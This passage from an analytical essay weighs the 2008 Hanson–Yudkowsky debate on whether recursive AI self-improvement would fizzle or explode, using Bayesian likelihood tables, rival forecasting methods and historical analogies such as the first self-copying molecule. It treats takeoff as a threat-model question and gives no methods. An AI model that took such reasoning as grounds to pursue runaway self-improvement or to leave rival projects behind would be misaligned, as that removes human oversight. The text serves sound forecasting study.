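|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% |
| High | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% |
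| Nearly complete | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

One loop with high closure shifts the odds as much as 21 loops with low closure. Even this comparison overstates the combined weight of the weak precedents, because multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that the cases are independent. Toolmaking and chip design both depended on human designers. Once you know that this dependence kept toolmaking from running away, you can predict the same for chip design on either view, so the likelihood ratio for chip design moves even closer to 1.

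A surprising outcome would be much stronger evidence. A loop with low closure has a 0.01 probability of running away on the fizzle view and a 0.05 probability on the runaway view, so if one had run away, the odds of the runaway view would be multiplied by five.

High closure alone does not make a precedent strong evidence. EURISKO could rewrite almost all of its own rules, which seems to place it near the bottom of the table, but it knew very little. People who expect an explosion generally expect it from an AI that is already good at research, so on their view, too, EURISKO was likely to stall.

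This kind of reply is fair but easy to abuse. Someone who finds an excuse for every loop that stalled can put 0.95 in every row, and then no precedent will count against the runaway view. The remedy is to state in advance how much closure and ability a loop should need to run away.

Applying Bayes's theorem to history also risks counting the same evidence twice. The theorem describes how to respond to new information, but anyone with an opinion about AI already knows that toolmaking did not explode, and that knowledge may have shaped their starting odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general obstacle to fitting analogies into Bayesian reasoning. The table works better as a check on how much a precedent could ever have shifted the odds.

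### Two ways to reason about distant cases

In November 2008, Hanson estimated the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%. Moving from 10% to 1% raises the odds against from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. If each precedent shifts the odds by a factor of 1.04, that would take about 58 independent precedents. Nobody has nearly that many, and Hanson attributed the disagreement to a difference in method. He relied on concepts that economists had already applied to many kinds of growth, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few others had adopted.

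"Test Near, Apply Far", one of the essays that Hanson and Yudkowsky published together, explains Hanson's rule of testing ideas on nearby cases first. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on something else. The best test uses many similar questions that will soon have answers, along with rival forecasts for comparison. Likewise, if a physicist explained the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, Hanson would want to know where to find or make some nearby, because he thinks it is "way too easy" to invent theories.

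In 2008 this rule left little to test except history, but by 2026 there were near cases in AI itself. Someone can now test a theory of self-improvement within weeks by using it to predict how much an agent will gain from rewriting the code around a fixed language model, then measuring the gain.

Yudkowsky set out his alternative in "The Weak Inside View". Engineers understand every part of a moon rocket precisely enough to calculate the path of a flight nobody has made before. He calls this kind of calculation the strong inside view. People planning an ordinary project tend to be too optimistic about the details, so they do better to take the outside view and assume that it will go about as well as similar projects did. He thinks neither works when something new changes the underlying causes, because nobody can calculate the result, and people end up arguing about which past cases are similar.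 For such cases he recommends a weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments are lopsided.

He again uses Moore's law as an example. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. If much faster minds replaced the human engineers, he would confidently predict faster progress, but not that the doubling time would halve or even that growth would remain exponential.

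This rule is sensible, but it permits less than Yudkowsky wanted to conclude. The arguments are lopsided in favor of the view that capable AI would speed up AI research, and events have supported that view. Whether the loop would then explode depends on whether its gain stays above 1, and estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Two weeks later, in *Hard Takeoff*, he presented an explosive takeoff as a qualitative prediction, but it is a prediction about a number crossing a threshold, the kind he had said his method could not provide.

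Yudkowsky also wondered how often reasoning about causes had beaten simple extrapolation when the two conflicted. He could not think of a historical case, but said he might not know enough history. Hanson was not very confident in his own method either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the next change in economic growth did not fit the pattern of the earlier ones, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

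### Is being unprecedented a precedent?

Yudkowsky also argues from history that processes unlike anything before them have appeared in the past. For billions of years, stars formed and burned out, but a long-lived star did not pass on its advantages to other stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a group of molecules, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of which made them better at copying themselves, so improvements could accumulate for the first time. Yudkowsky thinks no extrapolation from earlier events could have predicted this. He doubts he would have foreseen it himself and says he might have expected the copies to fill their tidal pool and stop.

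In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have seen all of history up to the first humans but have never encountered intelligence. Believer thinks that brains with language may soon design complex machines much faster than natural selection can. Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so. Skeptic adds that a hand-axe is far less impressive than a dividing cell, and that brains have no ribosomes, the structures that cells use to build proteins. Skeptic also expects diminishing returns.

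These objections are reasonable, but they all turn out to be wrong. Even Believer is far too cautious. His boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains might need only ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Skeptic complains that nothing like this has ever happened, and Believer cites the first self-copying molecule as a precedent. That molecule and the human brain were both new optimizers that transformed the planet. Treating them as a reference class doesn't give a probability, though, because Yudkowsky picked them for their success and we don't know how many other optimizers there have been. The immune system, for example, mutates and selects antibodies within weeks, far faster than natural selection could change the animal, yet it has not transformed the planet.

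When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether his story was just a surface analogy, he agreed that it was, adding that the debate would have been over if it proved anything. He meant the story to counter the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound absurd. He also said that he chose his analogies using knowledge that they did not contain. Another reader concluded that the story shows radical change to be possible but not probable.

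Philosophers make a similar distinction between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing how probable it is. Charles Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". That was enough for him to ask whether natural selection explained many other facts, and those facts became his main evidence for it.

A small starting probability can still make a large difference. If later evidence multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 1,000, a starting probability of one in a million rises to about 0.1%, while one in twenty rises to about 98%. The first self-copying molecule is a good reason not to start at one in a million just because an intelligence explosion would be new. It is equally a reason to take other new outcomes seriously, including unprecedented obstacles to self-improvement.

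Hanson replied that early humans could not pass their better brains on to chimpanzees because genes rarely cross between species, so the benefits stayed with one lineage. Among people, inventions also spread by imitation, which has limited how far the first group to have one can get ahead. He asked what would stop improvements in AI from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install a better brain algorithm in themselves even if an AI invented one. That is true, but another AI developer could copy the algorithm. Copying would make it harder for one project to leave all the others behind, but it could also speed up the whole industry.
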